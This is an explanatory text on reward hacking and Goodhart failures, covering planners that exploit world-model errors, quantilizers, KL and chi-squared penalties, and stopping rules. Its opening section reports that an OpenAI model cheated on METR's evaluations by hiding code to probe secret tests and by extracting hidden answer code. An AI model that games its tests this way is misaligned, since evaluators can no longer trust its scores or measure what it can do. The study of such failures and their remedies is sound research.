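METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task a system can complete. A system's *50 per cent time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the system is expected to complete half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported its attempt to measure this for OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating:

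| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

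METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and anything near 270 hours is far beyond the range in which the test is reliable. Even the lowest estimate depends on how much of the cheating METR caught. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, though METR says this did not change any of its conclusions.

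The evidence here suggests that the system manipulated the measurement. It obtained information about the tests or the answer that it wasn't supposed to have, so a passing score no longer showed that it could do the task. In an extremal failure, the system would attempt the task without manipulating the measurement, but its score would be wrong because the attempt was unlike those the test was designed for. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for such manipulation, and warned that their formulas might stop holding once systems became capable of it.

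The evaluation doesn't show how GPT-5.6 Sol came to behave this way. METR tested a finished model, and OpenAI had not necessarily trained it to maximise its score on these tasks. METR adds that the prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

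## How do planners exploit errors in a learned model of the world?

A planner with a perfect proxy can still fail as badly as a policy trained on a flawed reward if it relies on a faulty world model. *Model exploitation* means choosing a plan because the world model wrongly predicts that it will succeed.

### Planning inside a world model

A robot that learns purely by trial and error needs a very large number of attempts, which can be slow, expensive or dangerous. A world model lets it make most of those attempts in simulation. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describes the basic procedure, which comes down to four steps:

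1. The robot acts in the real world under some base policy and records what happens. Each record, called a *transition*, contains a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state.
2. A training procedure fits the world model to these transitions, usually by minimising the average squared difference between predicted and recorded next states.
3. A planner proposes many sequences of actions, simulates each one in the model and adds up the predicted rewards.
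4. The robot carries out the sequence with the highest total, or only its first action.

In *model predictive control*, the robot carries out just the first action, observes what really happened and plans again from there.

A planner can make thousands of predictions before each real action. Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, count them for several planners. TD-MPC2, a system for controlling simulated robots, tries 512 sequences of three actions, moves its sampling towards the best of them, and does this six times, which takes 9,216 predictions. An older planner, PlaNet, needs 120,000. Choosing the best of many simulated plans resembles best-of-n sampling with a reward model, and it carries the same risk of choosing an option because the model overrates it.

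A developer can also train a policy inside the world model instead of the real environment. The robot then doesn't need to search when it acts, but the training still searches for whatever behaviour scores best in the model.

### How a perfect goal can lead to a bad plan

Suppose a warehouse cart must reach a shelf as soon as possible without hitting it, and has 3 metres to brake. The brakes reduce its speed by 2 metres per second each second, so it needs v²/4 metres to stop from a speed of v. The planner instead uses a world model learned from trips at between 1.5 and 2.5 metres per second, which predicts a stopping distance of v − 1 metres. On those trips, the prediction is within about 6 centimetres of the true distance.

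The planner looks for the highest speed from which the model predicts a stop within 3 metres, and finds 4 metres per second. The cart actually needs 4 metres to stop from that speed, so it hits the shelf while still moving at 2 metres per second. The highest speed from which it could have stopped in time was about 3.5 metres per second.

The goal is correct here. It rules out hitting the shelf, and the planner chose a plan that the model predicted would avoid it. A more thorough search would not have helped. A planner that considered only speeds up to 3 metres per second would have stopped safely, because the model's error is harmlessly small at those speeds.

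Gammelli and colleagues explain that such failures arise because fitting the model reduces its average prediction error on the recorded transitions, whereas the robot needs accurate predictions for the plan it chooses. They note that the basic procedure works for fairly well-behaved systems whose data cover the possible states and actions well. Otherwise, the optimisation tends to favour plans that look good only because the model is wrong about them.

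If the model underrates an excellent plan, the planner overlooks it and takes the next best. It then loses at most the difference in value between the two plans, provided the model is right about the second. The loss from choosing an overrated plan has no such limit, because that plan can be arbitrarily bad.

### How one-step errors compound

To simulate a plan, the planner feeds each predicted state back into the model as the starting point for the next prediction. Small errors can therefore build up, which researchers call *compounding error*.

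If each prediction independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a simulation of 10 steps is entirely right 90 per cent of the time, and one of 100 steps only 37 per cent of the time.

The damage also depends on how the system responds to small differences. Suppose each prediction adds an error of 1 millimetre, and the system doubles any existing error at each step, as might happen with a pole balanced on its end. After 10 steps the prediction is wrong by 1,023 millimetres. If the system halves existing errors, like a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl, the total error stays below 2 millimetres. Two models with the same one-step accuracy can therefore be useful over very different numbers of steps.

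Predictions may also become less accurate as the simulation goes on. Once the simulated state has drifted away from everything in the recorded data, the next prediction is likely to have a larger error than the ones before it.

Compounding errors affect every plan, including one chosen at random, whereas exploitation arises because a search compares many plans and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. Long simulations make both problems worse. With four possible actions at each step, there are 64 plans of three steps and about a billion plans of 15 steps, so a search over longer plans has far more chances to find one that the model badly overrates.

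### The monsters that stopped firing

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) contains the best-known example of model exploitation. In a task based on the video game *Doom*, monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the agent. The agent's score is the number of time steps it survives, up to a limit of 2,100 (about 60 seconds). The task is considered solved if the agent survives for more than 750 steps on average over 100 games. Survival is the only goal, so the score has no flaw for the agent to exploit.

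Ha and Schmidhuber built a system with three parts. One network compressed each frame of the game into a short list of numbers. A second network learned from recorded play to predict the next compressed frame, given the current frame, the agent's action and a memory of what had happened so far. A very small controller chose the actions. They trained the controller entirely inside the second network's simulation of the game, then tested it in the real one.

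In the initial experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing. If a fireball did begin to form, the controller could sometimes make it disappear by moving in a certain way. These tricks don't work in the real game. The controller received the second network's memory as one of its inputs, which may have made them easier to find. *AI Finds A Way* retells the case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

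Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by making the simulation more random. The second network predicts a range of possible next frames with different probabilities, and the simulation draws one of them. A setting called the *temperature* controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 1, the simulation is as random as the network learned it should be. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest frames, and higher ones make the simulated game less predictable and harder. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures:

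| Temperature during training | Average score in the simulation | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that acted at random survived for 210 steps in the real game, slightly longer than the two controllers with nearly perfect simulated scores. The controller that did best in the real game had less than half their simulated score. At a temperature of 1.30, the simulation was so hard that the controller learned less and scored lower in the real game than the best one.

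*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the work, explains that a policy that exploits the model's errors usually does so by visiting states far from the training data, where the model's predictions are wrong. This explanation matches the extremal pattern.

But the results at low temperatures probably have another cause. At any given moment a monster will probably not shoot, so a simulation that nearly always draws the most likely next frame may contain hardly any fireballs. Almost any policy would survive in such a game, and the controller would learn nothing about dodging. The gap between 2,086 and 193 therefore partly reflects how badly the low temperature distorted the simulation for every policy, so the trick that stopped the monsters firing is better evidence of exploitation.

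The experiment also varied the simulation rather than the amount of optimisation, so it does not show whether longer training first raised and then lowered the real score. Scores varied widely between games, with a standard deviation of 556 steps at the best temperature. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify that temperature only by testing each controller in the real game, because the controller with the highest simulated score was the worst of the five in the real game.

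### Keeping simulations short

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner et al., 2019) deals with compounding error by simulating only a few steps at a time. The method picks a state that the robot really visited, simulates a few steps from there, sometimes only one, and uses the result to train the policy. It then repeats this from other real states. Because these states come from every stage of the task, the short simulations can still cover all of it.

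The theory in *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner et al., 2019) initially suggests not using the learned model at all, because in the worst case its error grows so quickly as the policy changes that the best simulation length is zero steps. When Janner et al. measured the error, it grew slowly enough that short simulations were worth using.

Janner and colleagues also compared the returns (total rewards) that the model predicted with the real returns on a simulated one-legged robot. The two were highly correlated. They concluded that a policy may not exploit its model at all if the model's simulations are short enough.

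Short simulations stop before the later consequences of an action appear. A robot that simulates only three steps ahead won't detect a dead end beyond them. Many systems therefore add a *value function*, a learned estimate of the rewards still to come after the simulation ends. This shifts part of the problem to the value function, because the planner now also favours plans that end in states that the function overvalues.

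### Measurements from a recent planner

Spieler and Behnke tested whether their own planner, Dream-MPC, exploits errors in its learned model. To choose each action, Dream-MPC uses a trained policy to generate five action sequences. It then adjusts each sequence slightly in the direction that most increases the predicted return, carries out the first action of the best sequence, and plans again.

Spieler and Behnke compared predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, in which a two-part pendulum with one motor must swing itself upright. Three separately trained agents each played ten test episodes. The planner looked 15 steps ahead and, unlike the main version, did not penalise uncertain plans. The differences in returns were small, so they suggest that the agent may not have exploited its model's errors. They think this is probably because the planner looks only a short way ahead, and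 add that replanning at every step may correct some of the errors.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison did not test it, since it did not vary how far ahead the planner looked or how often it planned. This version of Dream-MPC also performed poorly, averaging 147 out of a possible 1,000 points on Acrobot Swingup. It made one small adjustment to each of five sequences, which is a much weaker search than trying hundreds. The small gap could therefore mean that the model was accurate or that the search was too weak to find its faults.

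Spieler and Behnke also found that performance got worse in some environments when the planner looked further ahead or adjusted its action sequences more times. They suspect inaccuracies in the model, especially when the planner looks further ahead than the model was trained to predict. In a separate test on a simple pendulum, they measured how sensitive the predicted return was to small changes in the actions. As the simulations got longer, this sensitivity stayed reasonable with the true physics but became much more erratic with a learned model, so the planner had a less reliable guide to which changes would help.

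The evidence on value functions is more mixed. On Dog Run, a task that simulates a dog with 38 controls, TD-MPC2 overestimated values early in training but underestimated them by the end. Planners that exploit a value function should produce overestimates, so exploitation alone can't explain the later underestimates. Spieler and Behnke suggest that the cause is more complex.

They also found a value function that underrated good behaviour. They trained one version of TD-MPC2 without its planner, so that it explored less, then used its value function to evaluate a much better policy from another system. The value function gave nearly the same low value to every episode, probably because its training had included no states that led to high rewards. A planner that relied on this function would tend to miss good plans.

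In a further test on Dog Run, episodes with larger value errors tended to earn lower returns. The rank correlation was −0.74 when the policy acted without planning, −0.66 with a planner that sampled many sequences, and −0.59 with Dream-MPC. Spieler and Behnke take the weaker correlations as a sign that replanning at each step limits the damage from errors. The direction of cause is uncertain, though, because a dog that stumbles early may end up in unfamiliar positions, which could cause the value errors.

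### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

What matters for a planner's choice is whether its model ranks plans in the right order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) builds its definition on this idea. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π in the real world, with later rewards discounted, and let M(π) be the return that the world model predicts. The model is *exploitable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

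J(π) > J(π′) but M(π′) > M(π).

Suppose a delivery robot starts each day in building A or building B with equal probability. If it takes the lift, it delivers its parcel on time with probability 0.8 in either building. If it takes the stairs, it is always late. The model is right about everything except the lift in B, for which it predicts 0.88. Consider two policies:

| Chance of taking the lift in A | Chance of taking the lift in B | True chance of being on time | Predicted chance |
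|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 40.0% | 42.0% |
| 60.5% | 40% | 40.2% | 41.8% |

The second policy is better in reality but worse according to the model, so the model is exploitable. The paper's main theorem shows that almost every imperfect model has such reversals. It applies to any set that contains some policy and all the policies whose probabilities differ only very slightly from that policy's. On such a set, the model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies in their true order, or they all have the same value, either in reality or according to the model.

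The proof considers small changes to a policy. From any starting policy, one direction of change raises true value fastest and one raises predicted value fastest. If these directions differ even slightly, some other small change will raise true value while lowering predicted value, as in the table. The old and new policies then form a reversal. To avoid this, the two directions would have to match throughout the set. Value is a ratio of polynomials in a policy's probabilities, and the paper uses this fact to show that if the directions matched throughout a small region, the ranking of all policies would be the same under the model as in the real world.

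The theorem does not show that a planner will make a mistake. In the example, the best policy is to take the lift every time. The model also ranks this policy first, so a planner that uses the model will choose it despite the reversal. The reversal is only 0.2 percentage points in each direction.

The same result holds if the planner considers only policies within a small margin of the best, or only those that almost always take the same action in a given state. Reversals can therefore occur even among competent or consistent policies. But if the margin is measured in true value, any two policies within it differ in true value by at most that margin, so choosing the worse one loses very little.

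### The connection with reward hacking

The definition adapts one that Skalse and colleagues (2022) proposed for rewards in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Their first theorem is the counterpart of the result for world models. On a policy set of the same kind, any proxy reward that gives some policies different values is either hackable with respect to the true reward or ranks all policies in the same order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives both results from one general theorem about reversals.

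Skalse and colleagues' second theorem is more encouraging. For any true reward and a finite set of policies, there is a different, informative proxy that reverses none of the rankings among those policies. Gradually changing the true reward into its opposite eventually flips every ranking, but just before the first flip, two policies have equal scores. The reward at that point is such a proxy, because it fails to distinguish those two policies but reverses none of the rankings.

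The 2026 paper shows that this theorem also requires that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. In the earlier example with one state and two actions, the counts (10, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 10) do lie on one line. Any reward that favours the first action ranks the three policies in one order, any reward that favours the second reverses that order, and a reward that treats the actions equally gives all three the same score. As the reward changes into its opposite, all the policies therefore become equal at the same moment, so there is no safe proxy in between. The correction is small, because the visit counts of a varied set of policies will rarely all lie on one line.

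For world models, the paper found no such guarantee for finite sets. A designer can add, scale or reverse rewards freely, and the value of a policy changes in proportion. Transition probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1, and they affect value in a more complicated way. Even with conditions similar to those for rewards, there are tasks in which any model whose ranking differs from the true one causes a reversal.

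However, the paper's example of such a task is harmless. It has three policies. One earns a reward at every step whatever the transitions are, one never earns any, and the third falls in between. The three have the same, correct ranking under every world model, so a planner that compares them won't choose a worse policy over a better one. The example disproves a general guarantee but does not show that finite sets are dangerous. The exact conditions for safety on a finite set are still an open problem.

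For every reversal in the ranking of policies that a faulty world model causes, some faulty reward would cause the same reversal in the real world, but a faulty reward can also cause reversals that no faulty world model could. Suppose the true reward is 1 for pressing a red button and 0 for pressing a blue one, and the proxy swaps these values. Pressing blue then scores higher than pressing red. No error about how the world changes could cause this reversal, because the reward depends only on which button the agent presses.

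### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

Since small reversals are nearly unavoidable, the paper also examines when large ones are impossible. It calls a model *ε-exploitable* if there is some pair of policies where the first is better by more than ε in reality, but the second is better by more than ε according to the model.

How planners exploit errors in a learned model depends on how much later rewards count. The *effective horizon* is the total weight of all steps. It equals 1/(1 − γ) for a discount factor γ, which is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99.

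It also depends on the model's worst-case error, δ, which is the most the model misjudges the probability of any set of next states, across all states and actions. If δ is 0.01, the model never misjudges the chance of an action's immediate outcome by more than 1 percentage point.

If every reward is between 0 and 1, the theorem guarantees that no reversal exceeds ε on both sides as long as the effective horizon is at most

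H = (1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2.

The paper calls H the *safe horizon*. The table gives its length in steps:

| Worst-case model error, δ | Tolerated reversal of 0.1 | Tolerated reversal of 1 | Tolerated reversal of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 16.5 |
| 0.01 | 3.7 | 11 | 37.4 |
| 0.0001 | 32.2 | 101 | 321.8 |

With a tolerated reversal of 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. Making the model 100 times more accurate, by reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.0001, therefore extends the safe horizon only from 11 steps to 101. The paper also gives a rougher rule, that planning is safe if the effective horizon is below √(ε/δ).

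An example from the proof shows where the limit comes from. An agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends in a good state and nothing in a bad state, which it can never leave. In the good state, one action always keeps it there, and the other has a 1 per cent chance of sending it to the bad state. The model swaps the two actions' effects, so its worst-case error is 0.01.

With an effective horizon of 11, the safe action is worth 11 and the risky one 10. An agent that follows the model picks the risky one and loses 1, exactly the tolerated amount. With an effective horizon of 101, the safe action is worth 101 and the risky one 50.5. The error at each step is the same, but the agent now loses half of what it could have earned. Since the loss reaches the limit in this case, no one can improve the formula without knowing more about the task.

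For most tasks, the formula is too cautious. The paper compares it with the actual reversals in two small worlds, each with three states and an effective horizon of 10. In the first world, the formula allows reversals of up to 8.79, but the largest actual reversal was 0.66. In the second, it allows up to 8.52, and the largest was 4.35.

### What the safe horizon does not guarantee

Limiting reversals does not necessarily limit losses. The definition does not count a reversal between two policies if the model predicts nearly the same return for both, however much their real returns differ. In another of the paper's three-state worlds, the model predicts the same return for every policy, so no reversal is possible. In reality, the best policy returns about 5.7 and the worst about 1.2, and a planner that broke the tie at random could pick either.

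This problem is limited within the safe horizon, because the model misjudges the value of each policy by at most ε, so the planner can lose at most 2ε. With a tolerated reversal of 1 and an effective horizon of 11, the planner loses at most 2 out of a possible 11. Beyond the safe horizon, low measured exploitability does not by itself rule out a large loss.

The effective horizon describes how much a task's later rewards count, not how many steps a planner simulates. TD-MPC2 simulates only three steps, but it adds a value function that estimates the rewards after that, and the theorem doesn't account for errors in that function. A designer can shorten the effective horizon by discounting later rewards more heavily, as other researchers had recommended in 2015 for planners with little data. But this changes the goal. With an effective horizon of 11, a reward 50 steps away counts for less than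 1 per cent as much as an immediate one.

The results also assume a finite number of states and actions, and an agent that can observe its state fully. A robot's position and speed vary continuously, and its cameras show only part of its surroundings. The paper leaves these cases to future work.

The way the theorem measures error causes a further difficulty with continuous motion. Suppose a robot arm always moves exactly 100 millimetres, and the model predicts with certainty that it will move 101. The model gives no probability to what really happens, so its error is 1, the highest possible. The safe horizon is then only 1 + ε steps, the same as if the model had predicted a movement of several metres, even though an error of one millimetre would be acceptable for most purposes. A useful guarantee for robots would have to account for how far a prediction is from the truth.

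Finally, to use the formula, a developer needs to know the worst-case error over every state and action. Recorded transitions can be used to estimate the error only where they are plentiful, and a planner may choose states and actions for which there are none. In the cart example, the model is accurate to within about 6 centimetres on every recorded trip, but no measurement from those trips directly shows that its error at 4 metres per second is one metre.

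## Does optimising less hard prevent the failure?

A designer can try to prevent the failure by limiting how hard the system optimises. In the fertiliser example, the optimiser picks 20 units without a cap and gets a true value of −20. If the designer caps the amount at 2 units, the optimiser picks 2 and gets 1.6, which is better than the 0.9 available at the edge of the data. The best amount is 5 units, which would give 2.5, but nobody knows that.

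Any cap between 1 and 9 units gives a higher true value than the 0.9 reached at the edge of the data, but a cap of 15 gives −7.5. The fitted line does not show where the useful range ends. Researchers have proposed several subtler limits, and each depends on information that the proxy does not provide.

### Choosing at random from the best options

*Satisficing* means accepting any option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. A satisficer that accepts any predicted value of at least 1.5 would accept every amount of fertiliser from about 1.65 to 20 units. The true values of these amounts run from 2.5 down to −20, so the result depends on how the satisficer chooses among them.

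Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule for making that choice. Her *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises, starts from a trusted base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, each weighted by how likely the person is to take it. It ranks these actions by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top 10 per cent. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser over the actions in that distribution.

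This rule limits the harm from whatever the proxy leaves out. Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, and let c(a) be its *hidden cost*, the amount by which the proxy overstates its true value. Assume for now that this cost is never negative. The quantilizer keeps a set of actions whose base probabilities add up to q, then scales those probabilities up so that they add up to 1. Its probability Q(a) of taking any action is therefore at most D(a)/q. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

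expected hidden cost of the quantilizer ≤ (expected hidden cost of the base) / q.

If the base distribution has an expected hidden cost of 0.001, the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 0.01 with q = 0.1 and at most 0.1 with q = 0.01. It reaches these limits when all the costly actions are in the top-scoring fraction q, as in extremal Goodhart failure.

Suppose the proxy scores under the base are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table shows what a smaller q gains and risks:

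| q | Average proxy score | Hidden cost, at most | Average true value, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.001 | −0.001 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.01 | 1.74 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.1 | 2.57 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 | 2.37 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 10 | −6.04 |

As q shrinks, the score grows slowly, while the possible harm grows tenfold at each step. Of these values, 0.01 gives the best guarantee, but a designer would have to know the base's hidden harm to work that out.

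Taylor also proved that the quantilizer gets the highest average score of any strategy that never takes an action more than 1/q times as often as the base does. A strategy that exceeds this limit for some action risks more hidden harm, because all of the harm might come from that action.

### What a quantilizer needs from its base

The guarantee is relative to the quantilizer's base, so it offers little protection if the base is unsafe. In the fertiliser example, if the base spreads its choices evenly over the observed amounts, from 0 to 1, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks between 0.9 and 1 and averages a true value of 0.86, against 0.47 for the base. If the base spreads its choices evenly from 0 to 20, the same quantilizer picks between 18 and 20 and averages −17.1, against −3.3 for the base.

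Expected harm also adds up over repeated choices, so 100 choices with an expected harm of up to 0.01 each can have a total expected harm of up to 1. Harm that takes several actions to produce is a more serious problem. If each of ten successive choices can make an action ten times as likely, a harmful sequence of ten actions can become ten billion times as likely. The designer can avoid this by quantilizing whole plans instead of single actions. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and shows that computing the resulting policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

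The limit on how often a quantilizer takes harmful actions applies to good ones too. If a brilliant action has a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it at most one time in 10,000. So a quantilizer will rarely find solutions that people would almost never think of.

The guarantee also assumes that hidden costs are never negative, meaning that no action is better than its score. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee survives if actions can be better than their scores by a limited amount, but fails if there is no limit. Suppose 1 per cent of the base's actions are worth a million less than their scores and another 1 per cent are worth a million more. The base's average hidden cost is zero, but a quantilizer might select only the harmful group. If errors are unlimited in both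 directions, only pure imitation of the base has a guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. In one, the proxy rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward when the goal was to hop forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers learned by imitating only the human demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. In all three tasks they achieved more true reward than the agents that maximised the proxy, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied.

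### What a KL penalty restrains

Chatbot developers more often use a KL penalty. The policy maximises its average score minus β times its KL divergence from the base policy, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

(base probability) × exp(score/β),

which the designer then divides by the total over all answers, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call this policy π*. For any policy π, the objective equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when π is π*, so π* is the best choice.

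Suppose the base policy gives three kinds of answer. Ordinary answers have a score and a true value of 0, and better answers have 1 for both. A rare faulty kind, which appears once in 100,000 answers, scores 10 but is worth −10. The table shows how the best policy changes as the penalty weakens:

| Penalty strength β | Ordinary | Better | Faulty | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 90% | 10% | 0.001% | 0.10 |
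| 5 | 88% | 12% | 0.007% | 0.12 |
| 2 | 84% | 15% | 0.14% | 0.14 |
| 1 | 65% | 20% | 16% | −1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 0.02% | 99.97% | −10.0 |

Weakening the penalty helps at first, because it shifts the policy from ordinary answers to better ones. But as β falls from 2 to 1, the share of faulty answers grows more than a hundredfold. The penalty on an answer grows only with the logarithm of its rarity, so a large enough error in the score outweighs it, however rare the answer is.

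A KL penalty rules out answers that the base policy would never give. If all scores lie within a range of width R, it also makes no answer more than exp(R/β) times as likely as before, which limits hidden harm in the same way as a quantilizer does. This guarantee doesn't hold if scores are unbounded, and Kwa and colleagues proved that heavy-tailed errors can then make the penalty completely ineffective. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

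### Stopping before true reward falls

Stopping early would prevent the failure if the designer knew when to stop. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for a stopping rule that does not require measuring the true reward during training. They first checked how often the failure occurs in simple simulated worlds such as grids, trees and randomly generated environments with up to 512 states. They built each proxy by blending the true reward with a second, random reward, then optimised the proxy with increasing strength.

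True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of about 30,000 cases, which shows that the pattern can occur without a learned reward or a complicated task. The percentage depends on how the worlds and proxies were generated, so it does not estimate how often real training fails.

The explanation uses the polytope of visit counts. The proxy and true reward are both linear in these counts, so each has a fixed direction in which it rises fastest. If the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction also raises true reward. Once the policy reaches the boundary of the polytope, it can raise the proxy further only by moving along the boundary, which may lower true reward.

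Optimising a proxy can first raise true value and then lower it. Suppose x and y can't be negative, 2x + y can be at most 3, true value is x, and the proxy is x + y. The directions in which true value and the proxy increase fastest are 45 degrees apart. An optimiser that starts at (0.5, 0.5) raises x and y equally until it reaches the boundary at (1, 1), and true value rises from 0.5 to 1. The proxy can still rise, because each reduction in x allows y to increase by twice as much. The optimiser therefore moves along the boundary to (0, 3), where the proxy is 3 and true value is 0.

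The relation between proxy and true value is the same everywhere in this triangle, but at the wall some moves are no longer possible. Similarly, the content recommender began to sacrifice diversity only once it had used its spare budget. Such a fall in true value is therefore not evidence that the representation has become less accurate far from its data.

Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule relies on the proxy rising more slowly along a wall. The designer supplies an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance in visit counts falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction. In the triangle, with θ = 45 degrees, the threshold is 1. The proxy gains 1.41 per unit of distance on the way to the wall and 0.45 along it, so the rule stops the optimiser at (1, 1), just before true value starts to fall.

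The rule has to be safe for every true reward within the angle θ of the proxy, so it can stop when continuing would have been better. For example, y is also 45 degrees from the proxy. If true value had been y instead of x, sliding along the wall would have raised it from 1 to 3, but the rule would still have stopped at 1. In the simulated worlds, the rule prevented every fall in true reward but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

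The rule mainly needs the angle between the two rewards. Karwowski and colleagues could calculate it because they had created both rewards, but a developer would have to estimate it, for example by asking experts to judge some behaviour. If the estimate is too low, the rule may give no protection. The rule also needs the visit counts, which take a lot of work to estimate in a large environment. If the proxy's rate of gain does not fall steadily during training, the rule may stop training too early, but it still prevents the fall in true reward.

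### Penalising changes in what the policy visits

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that people trust a proxy because it tracks what they want under familiar behaviour. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for such a proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. This definition excludes proxies that were unrelated to the goal from the start and policies that merely improve less than their designer hoped.

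They then prove a lower limit on the improvement in true reward. Measure each improvement over the base policy in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence between the visit counts of the new policy and those of the base. Then

true improvement ≥ (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

Suppose a policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If the proxy's correlation with true reward is 0.8, true reward is certain to improve when χ² is below 2.8. The limit is 1.3 for a correlation of 0.5 and 50 for a correlation of 0.99. Raising the proxy this much always takes a χ² of at least 1, so when the correlation is weak, improvement is guaranteed only over a narrow range of χ².

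The formula also shows that a quantilizer that makes a single choice needs a high correlation to get such a guarantee. If scores are normally distributed and q = 0.1, the quantilizer raises the proxy by 1.75 standard deviations and has a χ² of 9, so the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the correlation is above 0.81. For q = 0.01, the correlation must be above 0.96.

Developers normally apply the KL penalty to a policy's choice of action in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalise changes in how often the agent visits each state, because a small change in actions can take it to very different places. Suppose a base policy has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaving a safe state at each step, and a new policy has a 1 per cent chance. The KL divergence at each step is only 0.014 nats, but over 100 steps the chance of leaving rises from about 10 per cent to 63 per cent. Laidlaw and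 colleagues prove that almost no form of penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward. They prefer chi-squared to KL divergence because it is far more sensitive to large increases in rare behaviour.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations that Pan and colleagues had used, on a chatbot, and on a small world in which a robot waters tomatoes. In the insulin task they treated the patient's health as the true reward and cost as the proxy, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' choice. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands:

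| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visit counts | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

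Every policy did worse than its base policy when trained without a penalty, and better when trained with a chi-squared penalty on visit counts. In the traffic and insulin tasks, the chi-squared penalty gave about 85 per cent of the improvement that came from training on the true reward, but in the pandemic task it gave only 11 per cent. The ordinary KL penalty on actions gave no clear improvement in either the pandemic or the insulin task.

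In the chatbot experiment, each answer counts as a single action, so penalising visit counts is equivalent to penalising actions. Only the type of divergence differed, and chi-squared did slightly better. But in the pandemic task, a KL penalty on the states visited gave the best result, −10.24.

These figures show each method at its best penalty strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues found by measuring true reward. A developer who could measure true reward that well would have less need for a proxy. The theory suggests a strength based on the correlation r, but estimating r also requires measuring true reward, on the base policy's behaviour. This is easier than measuring it on the optimised policy's behaviour, because the base policy's behaviour is familiar and can be measured before training. Penalties on visit counts also worked over a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions,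 so an approximate value of r might be enough. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* is a 2026 follow-up that builds on the same definition.

### How many samples are safe?

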